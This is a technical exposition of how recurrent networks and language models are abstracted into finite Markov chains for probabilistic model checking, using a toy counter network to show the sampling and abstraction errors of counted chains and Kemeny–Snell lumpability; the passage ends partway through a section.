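# Statistically Estimated and Sound Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models

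## Recurrent networks, language models and finite abstractions

A neural sequence model is a neural network that reads or writes symbols one after another, such as words, sensor readings or a controller's moves. The older kind, the recurrent neural network, stores a vector called the hidden state and updates it with every symbol. Language models also write text one step at a time, but most store the past differently. Anyone who uses such a network to control a system wants to know that it is safe, for instance that it reaches a failure state with probability below 1%.

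Probabilistic model checkers can already answer such questions for finite systems. These programs take a finite description of a random system and a property written in a formal logic, and compute whether the property holds. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe their use on airbags, pacemakers and communication protocols, including models of Bluetooth with more than 10^10 states. A network whose hidden state is a vector of real numbers has no finite description to give such a program, so researchers check a small finite model of the network instead, called a finite abstraction. One family of methods groups the hidden states that the network visits on sample data and counts how often it moves from group to group. The other builds a finite model that contains every behaviour of the network, which makes the abstraction sound.

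### The network as a state machine

Write h for the hidden state and x for the incoming token, one symbol from a finite alphabet. A recurrent network computes its next hidden state as

h' = f(h, x).

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, define a recurrent network by its number k of hidden units, a transition function f, an initial state, and an output function g that computes an answer from the current state. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives one definition that covers both finite automata and recurrent networks, where the set of states is finite for an automaton and all of k-dimensional space for a network. The hidden vector is the network's concrete state, and together with the remaining inputs it determines everything the network does next.

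In the simplest recurrent cell, f multiplies h by a weight matrix W, adds a token-specific vector v_x and a constant vector c, and applies a simple function to each unit of the result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The smallest interesting case has one hidden unit, so that W, v_x and c are plain numbers. Take an alphabet of two tokens, a and b, and set W = 1, c = 1, v_a = 0 and v_b = −3. With b = 1 when the token is b and b = 0 when it is a, the network becomes

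h' = ReLU(h + 1 − 3b), starting from h = 0.

Token a adds one to the hidden state h. Token b subtracts two and replaces any negative result with 0, so it sends 0, 1 and 2 to 0. The hidden state of this "counter network" therefore counts the a's since the last b. A run fails when h reaches 3, which takes three a's in a row, and the analysis stops the run there. If the run continued, token a would move h from 3 to 4, but token b would move it from 3 to 1, and h would no longer be a correct count.

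### Where the randomness enters

The function f is deterministic, because training has fixed the weights and f only multiplies, adds and applies ReLU. The counter network passes through 1, 2 and 0 every time it is run on the string aab. A statement such as "the network fails with probability 1/8" is therefore always about the network together with a source of tokens.

That source can be the outside world, as when a network classifies incoming text, or the network itself. A language model turns its state into a probability for each possible next token, a decoder draws one token from those probabilities, and that token becomes the next input. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the output of this step as a sample from a distribution when the pseudo-random number generator is not fixed, and as a deterministic function of its inputs once the generator's state, the weights,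 the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are all fixed. Treating the draw as random is a reasonable modelling choice, since users rarely control the generator.

Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result, and on a busy server that order can change with the number of requests processed together. Horace He measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He generated 1,000 completions of one prompt with the language model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, the setting at which the decoder always takes the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens; at the 103rd, 992 had one token and 8 had another. After he swapped in routines whose results do not depend on the number of requests, all 1,000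 matched. The function is therefore still deterministic if the batch size counts as one of its inputs. In the experiments in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect was negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Since the definitions above treat f as one fixed function, a conclusion about f applies to a deployed server only up to numerical shifts of this kind.

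### Why a transformer's state is its whole context

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer has no single vector that serves as h. It computes the scores for the next token from the activation vector at the newest position, but that vector is not the full state, because the token after next also depends on what the network stored for all the earlier positions. Two contexts can therefore have the same vector at the newest position, and so the same probabilities for the next token, but give different probabilities one token later.

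Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) show in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a transformer fits the recurrent pattern h' = f(h, x), except that its state grows without limit. The state consists of the key and value matrices in each layer, which both gain a row for every token the transformer reads. Since the tokens in the context determine these matrices, the context itself can also be treated as the state.

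In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) count these states for a model that sees at most K tokens from a vocabulary of T. Each string of length up to K is a state, so there are on the order of T^K. Two tokens and a window of three give 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and the paper includes the full transition table for a toy model of that size. For GPT-3 they estimate about 10^9632 possible transitions, far more than the 10^10 states of the Bluetooth models. Most of the strings are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts as T·b^(K−1), where b is the small number of tokens that can sensibly come next, but this still grows exponentially with the window.

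Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use strings as states but keep only some of them. At each step from a given prompt, they keep just enough of the most probable next tokens to reach a chosen total probability, such as 0.9, or a chosen number of tokens, and they stop after a set length. The rest of the probability goes into terminal states whose text is not examined. A model checker then computes exact results for the strings they kept. If the kept tokens only just reach 0.9 at every step, then after ten tokens the kept strings have a total probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a finding that no biased text occurs would cover about a third of what the language model writes.

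### Finite models and the properties to check

A Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, a starting state and, for every pair of states, a probability of moving from the first to the second. These probabilities depend only on the present state, and those leaving any state add up to 1. For example, if a and b come from independent fair coin tosses, the counter network is a Markov chain on 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it moves from 2 to 3 or to 0 with probability 1/2 each.

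A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state, something outside the model picks an action, which fixes the probabilities of the next move. For example, an opponent might pick the coin for each token, either a fair one or one that gives *a* with probability 0.6. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that such models suit security analysis, because the choices can represent an attacker's moves and the model checker can compute the worst case over all of them. In *DeepCruiser* (2018), the choices are the inputs to a trained recurrent network. An interval Markov decision process gives only a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability.

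A cluster, or abstract state, is a set of concrete states that the finite model treats as one. The clusters in the counter network are Z = {0}, M = {1, 2} and the unsafe cluster U = {3}. For networks of realistic size, *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie et al., 2019) projects the hidden vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most and cuts each direction into equal intervals. Each box of the resulting grid is a cluster.

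A reachability probability is the probability that a run visits a given set of states, either at any time or within a fixed number of steps. An example is the probability that the counter network visits U within 10 tokens.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite prefix of a run is enough to show a violation. For example, the string aaa violates "h stays below 3 for the first 10 tokens" at the third token. The probability that a safety property holds is 1 minus the probability of reaching a bad state.

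An input model is what one assumes about the tokens. It can be a single distribution, a set of distributions, or no restriction at all. For the counter network, and failure within three tokens, the three options look like this:

- Tokens are independent, and a has probability 1/2. Failure has probability 0.5³ = 0.125.
- Tokens are independent, and the probability of a lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Failure has a probability between 0.4³ = 0.064 and 0.6³ = 0.216.
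- Any string can occur. Then aaa can occur and the network can fail, and there is no probability to state.

The assumption that tokens are independent matters here. Suppose instead that they arrive in pairs, aa or bb, each with probability 1/2. Half of all tokens are still a's, but the probability of failure within three tokens is now 1/4, because two pairs of a's are enough to cause it. The value of h is also no longer the state of a Markov chain, because when h = 0 the next token is certain to be b after the first b of a pair, but equally likely to be a or b after the second.

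Published methods sometimes leave the input model implicit. Khmelnitsky and colleagues state theirs, which is a distribution over words in which every letter is by default equally likely and the word ends after each letter with a fixed probability. Du and colleagues run their networks on the training data, so the probabilities they obtain describe that data and not necessarily the inputs the network receives later.

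### The true failure probabilities of the counter network

Suppose each token is independently a or b with equal probability. Within 3 tokens, the only string that leads to failure is aaa, which has probability (1/2)³ = 1/8.

For longer runs it is easier to count the strings that avoid failure. Let S(n) be the number of strings of length n without three a's in a row. Such a string, if it has at least three tokens, ends in b, in ba or in baa, and any safe string can stand in front of that ending. So

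S(n) = S(n−1) + S(n−2) + S(n−3),

with S(0) = 1, S(1) = 2 and S(2) = 4, since no string of two tokens can fail. All 2^n strings are equally likely, which makes the failure probability 1 − S(n)/2^n.

| Tokens read | Safe strings | All strings | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 4 | 13 | 16 | 3/16 ≈ 0.188 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 6 | 44 | 64 | 5/16 ≈ 0.313 |
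| 7 | 81 | 128 | 47/128 ≈ 0.367 |
| 8 | 149 | 256 | 107/256 ≈ 0.418 |
| 9 | 274 | 512 | 119/256 ≈ 0.465 |
| 10 | 504 | 1,024 | 65/128 ≈ 0.508 |

The network therefore fails within 10 tokens with probability 65/128, slightly more than one half. Each further token multiplies the chance of survival by about 0.92, so failure is certain over an unlimited run, and a useful property of this network has to specify a number of tokens. The property "failure within 10 tokens has probability at most 0.5" is false by less than one percentage point, so a finite model has to be quite accurate to give the correct verdict on it.

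### From the finite model back to the network

Khmelnitsky and colleagues use a finite automaton to check whether a network that accepts or rejects words meets a specification. The network meets it if the automaton accepts every word that the network accepts and the specification allows every word that the automaton accepts. A model checker can decide the second condition because the automaton and the specification are both finite. The first condition involves the network itself, so they resort to random sampling to check it.

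Building on a construction by Siegelmann, Marzouk uses the fact that a recurrent network with ReLU units can simulate any computer program, with one unit that takes the value 1 exactly when the program halts. Deciding whether that unit ever reaches 1 would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can decide for every such network whether it reaches a failure state. A method that never gives a wrong answer must therefore give no answer for some networks. Marzouk also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a network, used as a language model, agrees with a given probabilistic automaton, even when the automaton has only one state. These results assume exact arithmetic, because the simulated program keeps its memory in the digits of the hidden state. With rounded numbers the state space is finite but too large to enumerate, since 100 units of 32 bits each have 2^3200 possible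 states.

Some finite models are not designed to contain all of the network's behaviour. Du and colleagues call theirs an over-approximation because it contains every run they observed on the training data, plus others that pass through the same boxes. Runs that the training data never triggered can fall outside it. This matters little for their purposes, which are detecting manipulated inputs and generating tests, but it means the model alone cannot prove that a failure is impossible.

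The counter network shows a second difficulty, which remains even when the model leaves out no run. Its cluster M contains two states that are not equally close to failure. The token a leads from h = 2 into U, but from h = 1 it leads to h = 2, which is still in M. The probability of moving into U is 1/2 from h = 2 and 0 from h = 1. This violates lumpability, the condition under which the sequence of clusters is itself a Markov chain. A Markov chain over Z, M and U has only one probability for the step from M to U, whether it is counted from data or set in any other way, so it cannot match both states.

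## Markov chains built by counting transitions

The simplest way to choose that one probability is to run the network on sample data and use the observed frequency of the transition. The result is a Markov chain over clusters, called a counted chain.

### The construction on a short string

Most published versions follow the same steps:

1. Run the network on sample sequences and record the hidden vector after every token.
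2. If the vectors are long, project them onto a few directions.
3. Partition the vectors into clusters, either with a grid or with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one.
4. Replace every vector by its cluster and count how often each cluster directly follows each other cluster.
5. Divide each count by the number of recorded transitions that leave the same cluster.

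If N(A→B) is the number of recorded transitions from cluster A to cluster B, and N(A) is the number that leave A for anywhere, the counted probability is

P̂(A→B) = N(A→B) / N(A).

The counter network needs no projection, and it already has its clusters Z, M and U. On the string aababaaa its hidden state runs through 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, which gives the cluster sequence Z M M Z M Z M M U and these counts:

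| From | to Z | to M | to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| M | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The counted chain therefore moves from M to Z with probability 2/5, stays in M with probability 2/5 and fails with probability 1/5. From Z it always moves to M, because this string has no b while h is 0, but with fair coin tosses the network stays in Z half the time. Any transition missing from the data gets probability zero, however likely it is.

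### Three published versions

DeepStellar, the 2019 tool from Du and colleagues, follows these steps closely. The largest of its four test networks is a speech recogniser from Mozilla's DeepSpeech project with a state of 4,096 numbers, which Du and colleagues ran on 193,284 audio clips. The size of the model depends on how many directions (principal components) they keep and how many intervals they divide each direction into. For this recogniser, two directions with 5 intervals each gave 26 clusters, and six directions with 40 intervals each gave 15.8 million. Two vectors that differ only along the discarded directions share a box no matter how fine the grid is.

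In *Marble*, Du, Li and colleagues (2020) study how likely a network's output is to stay the same when a synonym replaces one word of the text. They call this probability the robustness at that word. Their finite model is a Markov decision process whose action is the synonym group of the incoming word. They count transitions separately for each pair of a cluster and a synonym group, and label each pair with the average robustness of its recorded vectors.

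Marble refines its clusters in a loop instead of using a fixed grid, starting with one cluster that contains every recorded vector. To obtain reference values, the tool replaces each word of the sample data with randomly drawn synonyms and records how often the output changes. If the values inside a cluster differ too much from their average, k-means sorts them into two groups, and a classifier trained to separate the corresponding hidden vectors splits the cluster in two. The loop then recounts everything and repeats until every pair is within the chosen threshold. Du and colleagues prove that no split can increase the mean squared error of the robustness labels on the sample data.

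Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, use k-means and then a learning algorithm called AAlergia. They write each training text as a sequence of clusters followed by the text's label, such as "positive". These sequences form a tree in which each node represents the beginning of a sequence and stores how many texts share it. AAlergia merges two nodes if they end in the same cluster and the probabilities of everything that can follow are similar enough, with a tolerance that shrinks as more texts pass through the nodes. The nodes that remain after merging are the states of the finite model.

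One cluster can therefore become several states. In the counter network, the beginnings ZM and ZMM both end in M, but only ZMM can continue to U. Given enough data, AAlergia would assign them to different states and recover the network's exact behaviour. With ten clusters, Dong and colleagues obtained a 48-state model for Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews and a 1,505-state model for IMDb reviews.

| Method | Partition | State of the finite model | Separate counts for |
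|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStellar | grid on principal components | one box | each box |
| Marble | repeated cuts in two | one cluster | each cluster and synonym group |
| Dong and colleagues | k-means | cluster histories with similar futures | each group of histories |

### Runs that the data never triggered

Du and colleagues claim only that DeepStellar's model "over-approximates the observed traces", the sequences of hidden states recorded on the training data. Suppose the training data for the counter network are the strings aab, aba and bab, whose cluster sequences are ZMMZ, ZMZM and ZZMZ. A model with every transition in these sequences contains all three.

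The finite model also allows ZMMM, which is a spurious behaviour, meaning one the model allows but the network cannot produce. In the network, h goes from 1 to 2 and then must either fall to 0 or reach 3. The model also has no cluster U, because none of the three strings contains aaa, so a model checker would report a failure probability of zero for any number of tokens. The model over-approximates the three strings but not the network as a whole, which can reach U.

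The same gap appears with larger training sets. One of DeepStellar's test criteria measures how far test inputs take the network into boxes that no training input has entered. On a recurrent network that classifies handwritten digits, the tool's generated images reached up to 2% of the unvisited boxes within three grid steps of the visited region. In Marble, the gap appears on ordinary data. Across the settings that Du and colleagues report for their LSTM networks (a common recurrent design), the model lacked on average 39.9% of the transitions that held-out news titles triggered, 11.1% of those from online comments and 21.3% of those from film reviews. Marble's transitions include the synonym group, so some of the missing ones only combine a familiar cluster with a word from a new group, but the counted model still has no probability for them.

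### What the counts converge to

More data removes some of these problems, so it is worth working out where the counts end up. Assume that tokens are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Each concrete state i then has a true probability p_i(B) of moving into cluster B. If the data visit state i of cluster A a total of N_i times, about N_i · p_i(B) of those visits lead to B. Adding over all states in A and dividing by N(A) gives the counted probability. As the data grow, the share N_i / N(A) settles at some weight w_i, and the counted probability converges to

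P̂(A→B) → Σ w_i · p_i(B), summed over the states i in A.

This is the average transition probability over the cluster, weighted by each concrete state's share of visits in the data. In the counter network, only h = 2 can lead from M to U, and it does so half the time, so the limit for M to U is half the share for h = 2.

That share depends on how the sample sequences are chosen. One option is to let every run continue until it fails. Then h = 1 gets twice as many visits as h = 2, because the network can reach h = 2 only from h = 1, and half the visits to h = 1 lead there. The weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the estimate from the counts converges to 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6.

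If we record only three-token strings, the states with a recorded next step are those before the first, second and third tokens. Before the second token, h is 1 with probability 1/2. Before the third, h is 1 with probability 1/4 (after ba) and 2 with probability 1/4 (after aa). On average, a string therefore contributes 3/4 of a visit to h = 1 and 1/4 of a visit to h = 2, so the limit is 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8.

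The network and the coin are the same in both cases. The probability of failing within a given number of tokens still comes out differently:

| Tokens read | Network | Chain from runs to failure (M to U = 1/6) | Chain from three-token strings (M to U = 1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.153 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.277 | 0.218 |
| 10 | 0.508 | 0.514 | 0.422 |

The network narrowly violates the property "failure within 10 tokens has probability at most 0.5". A model checker correctly reports a violation for the first chain but wrongly reports that the second chain satisfies the property. Both chains also assign a positive probability to failure after two tokens, which is impossible in the network.

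The first chain exactly matches the network's average of 14 tokens before failure, because counts from complete runs preserve the expected number of visits to each cluster. The second chain's average is 18. A counted chain can therefore give an exact long-run average but the wrong probability of failure within a fixed number of tokens.

The weights also depend on the input distribution. If the input a had probability 0.6, the weight from M to U estimated from runs to failure would be 0.225 instead of 1/6.

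### Sampling error and abstraction error

A counted chain differs from the network because of two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from counting finitely many transitions. If the visits were independent, the estimate of a true frequency of 1/6 would have a standard error of about 0.015 after 600 visits and 0.0015 after 60,000. Abstraction error comes from merging states that behave differently. With unlimited three-token strings, the estimated probability of moving from M to U becomes exactly 1/8, which is still wrong for both h = 1 and h = 2.

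Sampling error is most harmful for rare events, which safety questions are usually about. In a sample of eight random three-token strings, the chance that none of them is aaa is (7/8)^8, or about 34%. If aaa is missing, the counted chain has no path to U, and a model checker computes a failure probability of zero. A transition with a true probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 independent visits to its source state.

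Smaller clusters usually reduce abstraction error, but they leave fewer visits per cluster. DeepStellar's finest grid for one of the digit networks had 194,765 clusters and only 213,978 distinct transitions, about 1.1 per cluster. Many clusters in that model must have a single recorded successor with a counted probability of 1, which makes the chain close to a list of the training runs.

Marble's refinement loop reduces abstraction error in the output labels, but it doesn't compare where merged states go next. Suppose the counter network outputs "fail" or "safe" after each token, and a and b are treated as synonyms. Swapping the two tokens can change the output at h = 2 but not at h = 1, so a small enough threshold makes the loop split M into {1} and {2}, and the resulting model is exact. If the network failed only after four a's, the output would be "safe" after either token at both h =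 1 and h = 2. Their robustness values would be equal and the loop would leave them together, even though only h = 2 can move to the last state before failure. The theorem about shrinking error also concerns only the labels, and only on the sample data.

### Inputs as actions give no bound by themselves

The probabilities in Marble's model are averages obtained by counting. The model looks stronger than a counted chain because a model checker can compute the worst case over all actions, but taking the maximum over actions does not correct these averages.

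In the counter network, let the two tokens be the two actions. Under token a, cluster M moves to U from h = 2 and stays in M from h = 1. If a fair coin chooses the tokens and each run continues until failure, the transition counts give a probability of 1/3 for M to U under a. An opponent who wants the network to fail always plays a. In the finite model, the first a leads to M and the next two each have a 1/3 chance of moving from M to U, so the worst-case probability of failure within three tokens is 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/3 = 5/9. This is an underestimate, because the real network always fails on aaa. Within two tokens the model overestimates the worst case, giving 1/3 when the real network cannot fail.

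Du and colleagues do not claim such a bound. They feed the model the actual sequence of words and use it to estimate the robustness a few steps ahead, without maximising over actions.

### What the published experiments measured

DeepStellar is best known for detecting adversarial samples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misreads them. The abstract reports 97% accuracy. Du and colleagues compare each new input with reference inputs for which the network gives the same answer. For speech, they create the reference by running the network's transcript through a text-to-speech engine. For digits, they use training images with the label the network predicted. They measure similarity as the number of boxes both inputs visit divided by the number that either visits. For example, the sentences "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" have a similarity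 of 0.71. A simple classifier learns which similarities indicate an altered input.

The 97% (digits) and 89% (speech) are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the chance that a random altered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing. They are the best values among 13 grid settings. On speech, the score ranged from 50% to 89% depending on the grid, and the finest grids did no better than guessing. More importantly for a safety analysis, the similarity measure uses only which boxes or transitions an input visits, not the counted probabilities. The results are therefore evidence that the boxes separate clean inputs from altered ones at a well-chosen resolution, but they do not test the Markov chain.

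The same applies to DeepStellar's test generation, which was guided by how many new boxes each test reached. In six hours, it found 87,596 misclassified images for one digit network, while random testing found 2,219. For the other digit network, the figures were 69,777 and 19,738.

Du and colleagues test Marble by attacking the words it rates least robust. On news titles, this fooled the network in 20.1% of cases, compared with 11.7% for randomly chosen words and 14.9% for words chosen by POPQORN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds. Attacks on the words Marble rates most robust succeeded in 4.2% of cases. The ranking is therefore useful, but the probabilities behind it could still be inaccurate.

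Dong and colleagues report fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the finite model gives the same label as the network. According to their introduction, fidelity on real-world data is below 60% with an earlier method by Hou and Zhou, which keeps only the most frequent transitions, and over 90% with their own. In their results section, the averages for the two methods are 64% and 89% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and 62% and 96% on IMDb reviews of at most 50 words.

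To label a text, Dong and colleagues first run the network and record the clusters it visits. They follow this sequence through the finite model, and a model checker computes from the last state which label is more likely. The network computes its own label from its last hidden vector, and the finite model's prediction starts from the cluster containing that vector. High fidelity therefore shows mainly that the clusters separate positive from negative reviews, not that the model can predict which clusters the network will visit. A failure probability depends on those predictions.

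They also use the model to detect altered reviews, assuming that a finite model will be less sure of the label for such a text. With eight clusters, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.84 for Rotten Tomatoes and 0.93 for IMDb. They found no clear relation between this score and fidelity, so a model that agrees with the network more often is not necessarily better at detecting altered reviews.

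### Counted chains for language models and agents

*ReGA* (2025) applies the same construction to large language models. It clusters the model's internal vectors that represent safety-related content and counts transitions on safe inputs only. A low-probability transition is then a sign that a new input may be harmful. A zero count is informative here because the purpose is to flag whatever the safe data do not contain. The abstraction error may be harder to remove than in a recurrent network, because the vector at a transformer's newest position is only part of its state, and partitioning these vectors more finely does not recover the rest.

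*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a counted chain to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps such as tool calls. Each cluster groups similar steps, and every run ends in success or failure. To avoid zero probabilities, the method adds 1 to every count before dividing. In the counter network, this would give a positive probability to a direct move from Z to U, which cannot happen. *ProbGuard* (2025) adds a small constant only to transitions that the rules of the application permit, so a crashed car, for example, cannot go on to reach its destination.

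*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also tests the chain against the data, which the earlier experiments did not do. One test checks whether the last two clusters predict the next one better than the last cluster alone. With enough data, it would reveal the problem with M, since h is always 1 after ZM and always 2 after MM. Another test fits the chain on half the runs and compares its predicted time to success with the times observed in the other half. On seven sets of controlled traces, the predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by any given step differed by at most 0.053. The paper leaves raw traces from real agent benchmarks, such as the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench, to future work.

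## Lumpability, and why clustered hidden states usually lack it

A single probability for the step from M to U would be correct if h = 1 and h = 2 had the same chance of moving to U. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell generalized this idea in a theorem in their 1960 monograph on finite Markov chains. The theorem determines whether any given grouping of any Markov chain's states produces a sequence of groups that is also a Markov chain.

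### The condition of Kemeny and Snell

Let p_i(B) again be the probability that concrete state i moves into cluster B in one step. A partition is lumpable if, for every pair of clusters A and B,

p_i(B) = p_j(B) for all states i and j in A.

The pair may also be A and A, in which case the condition concerns the probability of staying put. As *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates the theorem, the condition is both necessary and sufficient, and the common values are the transition probabilities of the chain over clusters. The paper also repeats Kemeny and Snell's weather example, the Land of Oz:

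| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Rain and snow can form one cluster, "bad weather", because sun follows either of them with probability 1/4. They give different probabilities of rain tomorrow, but the total probability of bad weather is 3/4 after both. Sun and rain cannot form a cluster, because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 and rain with probability 1/4.

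To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose it holds and write p(A→B) for the common value. Take a run that has passed through the clusters A_0, …, A_n. Someone who sees only the clusters does not know which state of A_n the run is in. It is in state i with some probability q_i, which depends on the earlier clusters and on where the run started. The concrete chain is Markov, so its next step depends only on i, and therefore

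P(next cluster is B, given A_0, …, A_n) = Σ q_i · p_i(B) = p(A_n→B) · Σ q_i = p(A_n→B).

The weights q_i add up to 1 and drop out, and so does the influence of the history and the starting point. The visit shares in the limit of the counted probabilities drop out in the same way. For a lumpable partition, the counted probabilities therefore converge to the correct transition probabilities whatever mix of states the sample contains, and only sampling error remains.

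The condition is also necessary if the clusters are to form the same Markov chain for every starting distribution. A run that starts in state i of A moves to B on its first step with probability p_i(B), and one that starts in state j of A does so with probability p_j(B). A Markov chain over clusters has only one transition probability from A to B, so the two must be equal.

Lumpability presupposes that the concrete states form a Markov chain. For a network, this means that the probability of the next token may depend on the current hidden state but on nothing earlier. Even then, lumpability is a demanding condition, because merging the states of a Markov chain typically destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes.

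### Partitions that work only from some starting points

*State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* follows Kemeny and Snell in calling a chain strongly lumpable if its clusters form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. A chain is weakly lumpable if its clusters form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution.

A chain with three states x, y and d shows the difference. Let C = {x, y} and D = {d}:

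- From d, the chain moves to x or y with probability 1/2 each.
- From x, it also moves to x or y with probability 1/2 each.
- From y, it moves to d with probability 1/2, and to x or y with probability 1/4 each.

The partition is not strongly lumpable, because x and y are both in C but only y can move directly to D. But if the run starts at d, it is equally likely to be at x or y whenever it is in C, whatever clusters came before. It therefore moves from C to D with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 every time, and the clusters form a Markov chain. If the run starts at x, the probability of moving to D in the first step is 0 instead of 1/4.

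This example meets a sufficient condition for weak lumping used in *Lumpings of Algebraic Markov Chains arise from Subquotients* (2015). The condition is that each cluster has a fixed distribution over its states, and one step from any of these distributions produces a mixture of them. The paper calls Kemeny and Snell's necessary and sufficient condition complicated. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) treats strong lumping, which works from any initial distribution, as one extreme of weak lumping. The other extreme is exact lumping, which requires the initial distribution to match one fixed distribution within each cluster, as it does here.

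Weak lumpability is a fragile basis for a safety analysis because users do not all start a network from the same hidden state, and earlier text or a hostile input can put the network in the equivalent of x.

The counter network does not have even this weaker property, except in the trivial case where the run starts in U. Any other run can pass through h = 0, and its chance of moving from M to U then depends on whether it has just entered M or has already spent a step there. A chain whose state records the last two clusters could separate these cases. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) defines the corresponding condition, k-lumpability, and the next section covers longer memory.

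### Why nearby hidden vectors need not behave alike

K-means looks for clusters that minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres. That total does not depend on which vector follows which, so nothing in the procedure favours a lumpable partition.

The counter network shows what it favours instead. In a long sample of fair-coin runs that each continue to failure, h equals 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. With three centres, k-means has to merge two neighbouring values. Merging two values that are one apart and occur a and b times adds ab/(a+b) to the total:

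- Merging 0 and 1 adds 32/12, or about 2.67.
- Merging 1 and 2 adds 8/6, or about 1.33.
- Merging 2 and 3 adds 2/3, or about 0.67.

The optimal k-means clustering therefore puts the last safe state and the failure state together, so the resulting model cannot express the property. Even the partition into Z, M and U is better than this, because it keeps failure separate. The problem is general because failures are usually rare, and merging rare states adds little to the total that k-means minimizes.

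Distance in hidden space also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying all weights into a hidden unit by 100 and dividing all weights out of it by 100 leaves every output unchanged. But k-means then weighs that unit's differences 10,000 times as heavily and may cluster the vectors quite differently. Lumpability does not change, because it concerns only the probabilities of moving between sets of states.

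### The counted chain on the counter network

Counted on fair-coin runs to failure, the chain moves from M to U with probability 1/6, stays in M with probability 1/3 and returns to Z with probability 1/2. From Z it goes to Z or M with probability 1/2 each. It can fail within three tokens along three paths:

| Cluster path | Counted chain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Z M U | 1/12 | 0 |
| Z Z M U | 1/24 | 0 |
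| Z M M U | 1/36 | 1/8 |
| Total | 11/72 ≈ 0.153 | 1/8 = 0.125 |

The total is about a fifth too high, and most of it comes from spurious behaviours. The only path on which the network really fails has probability 1/36 in the chain, less than a quarter of the true value.

Better counting cannot fix this. Suppose a chain over Z, M and U starts in Z, moves from Z to M with probability 1/2, and moves from M to the failure state U with probability q. Failure within two tokens is impossible only if q = 0. But then the chain never fails, so its probability of failure within three tokens is 0 instead of 1/8.

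The chain and the network have similar probabilities of failure within 10 tokens (0.514 and 0.508) because the chain's errors at individual tokens partly cancel over longer runs. For example, the chain fails too often at the second token (0.083 against 0) and too rarely at the third (0.069 against 0.125). It overestimates the probability of failure within any length up to 13 tokens and underestimates it from 14 tokens on. At 14 tokens the chain gives 0.6467 and the network 0.6479, so a model checker run on the chain would confirm that failure within 14 tokens has probability at most 0.647, which is false for the network.

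The chain's error is below one percentage point at 10 tokens and over eight points at two, but a user could not tell this from the chain. Finding these errors requires the exact values, which are available here only because the network has four reachable states. For a large network, the chain gives an estimate without its error, and a small error on one property does not imply a small error on another. Error bounds exist for partitions that are close to lumpable, but they require a measure of how much the merged states differ, which the counts do not provide.

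### The same chain when token a becomes more common

Suppose token a has probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 when the network is used. The network then fails within three tokens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, but the chain estimated from fair coin tosses still gives 0.153.

An analyst who knows about the change can try to correct for it by reweighting the separate counts for each token with the new token probabilities. Under token a, the counts give 1/3 for M to U and 2/3 for M to M, which become 0.3 and 0.6 after reweighting. Alternatively, the analyst can collect new data. In runs to failure with the new distribution, h = 2 makes up 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, of the visits to M, and the counted probability of M to U becomes 0.426.

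| Model | Failure within 2 tokens | Failure within 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chain counted on fair coin tosses | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| Separate counts per token, reweighted to 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.459 |
| Chain recounted with a at 0.9 | 0.384 | 0.604 |
| Network | 0 | 0.729 |

Reweighting fails because the old counts reflect the old share of h = 2 in M, which has since risen from a third to almost a half. Recounting removes that error, so the remaining error in the third row is abstraction error. It is much larger than it was for fair coins, so a comparison on the original data would have been misleading about the chain's accuracy.

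### Clusters that match a learned automaton

A partition that puts each hidden vector in its own cluster is always lumpable, but it is useless for a network with millions of distinct hidden vectors. A partition can be both small and lumpable if the network has learned a finite automaton and each cluster consists of the hidden vectors that represent one automaton state.

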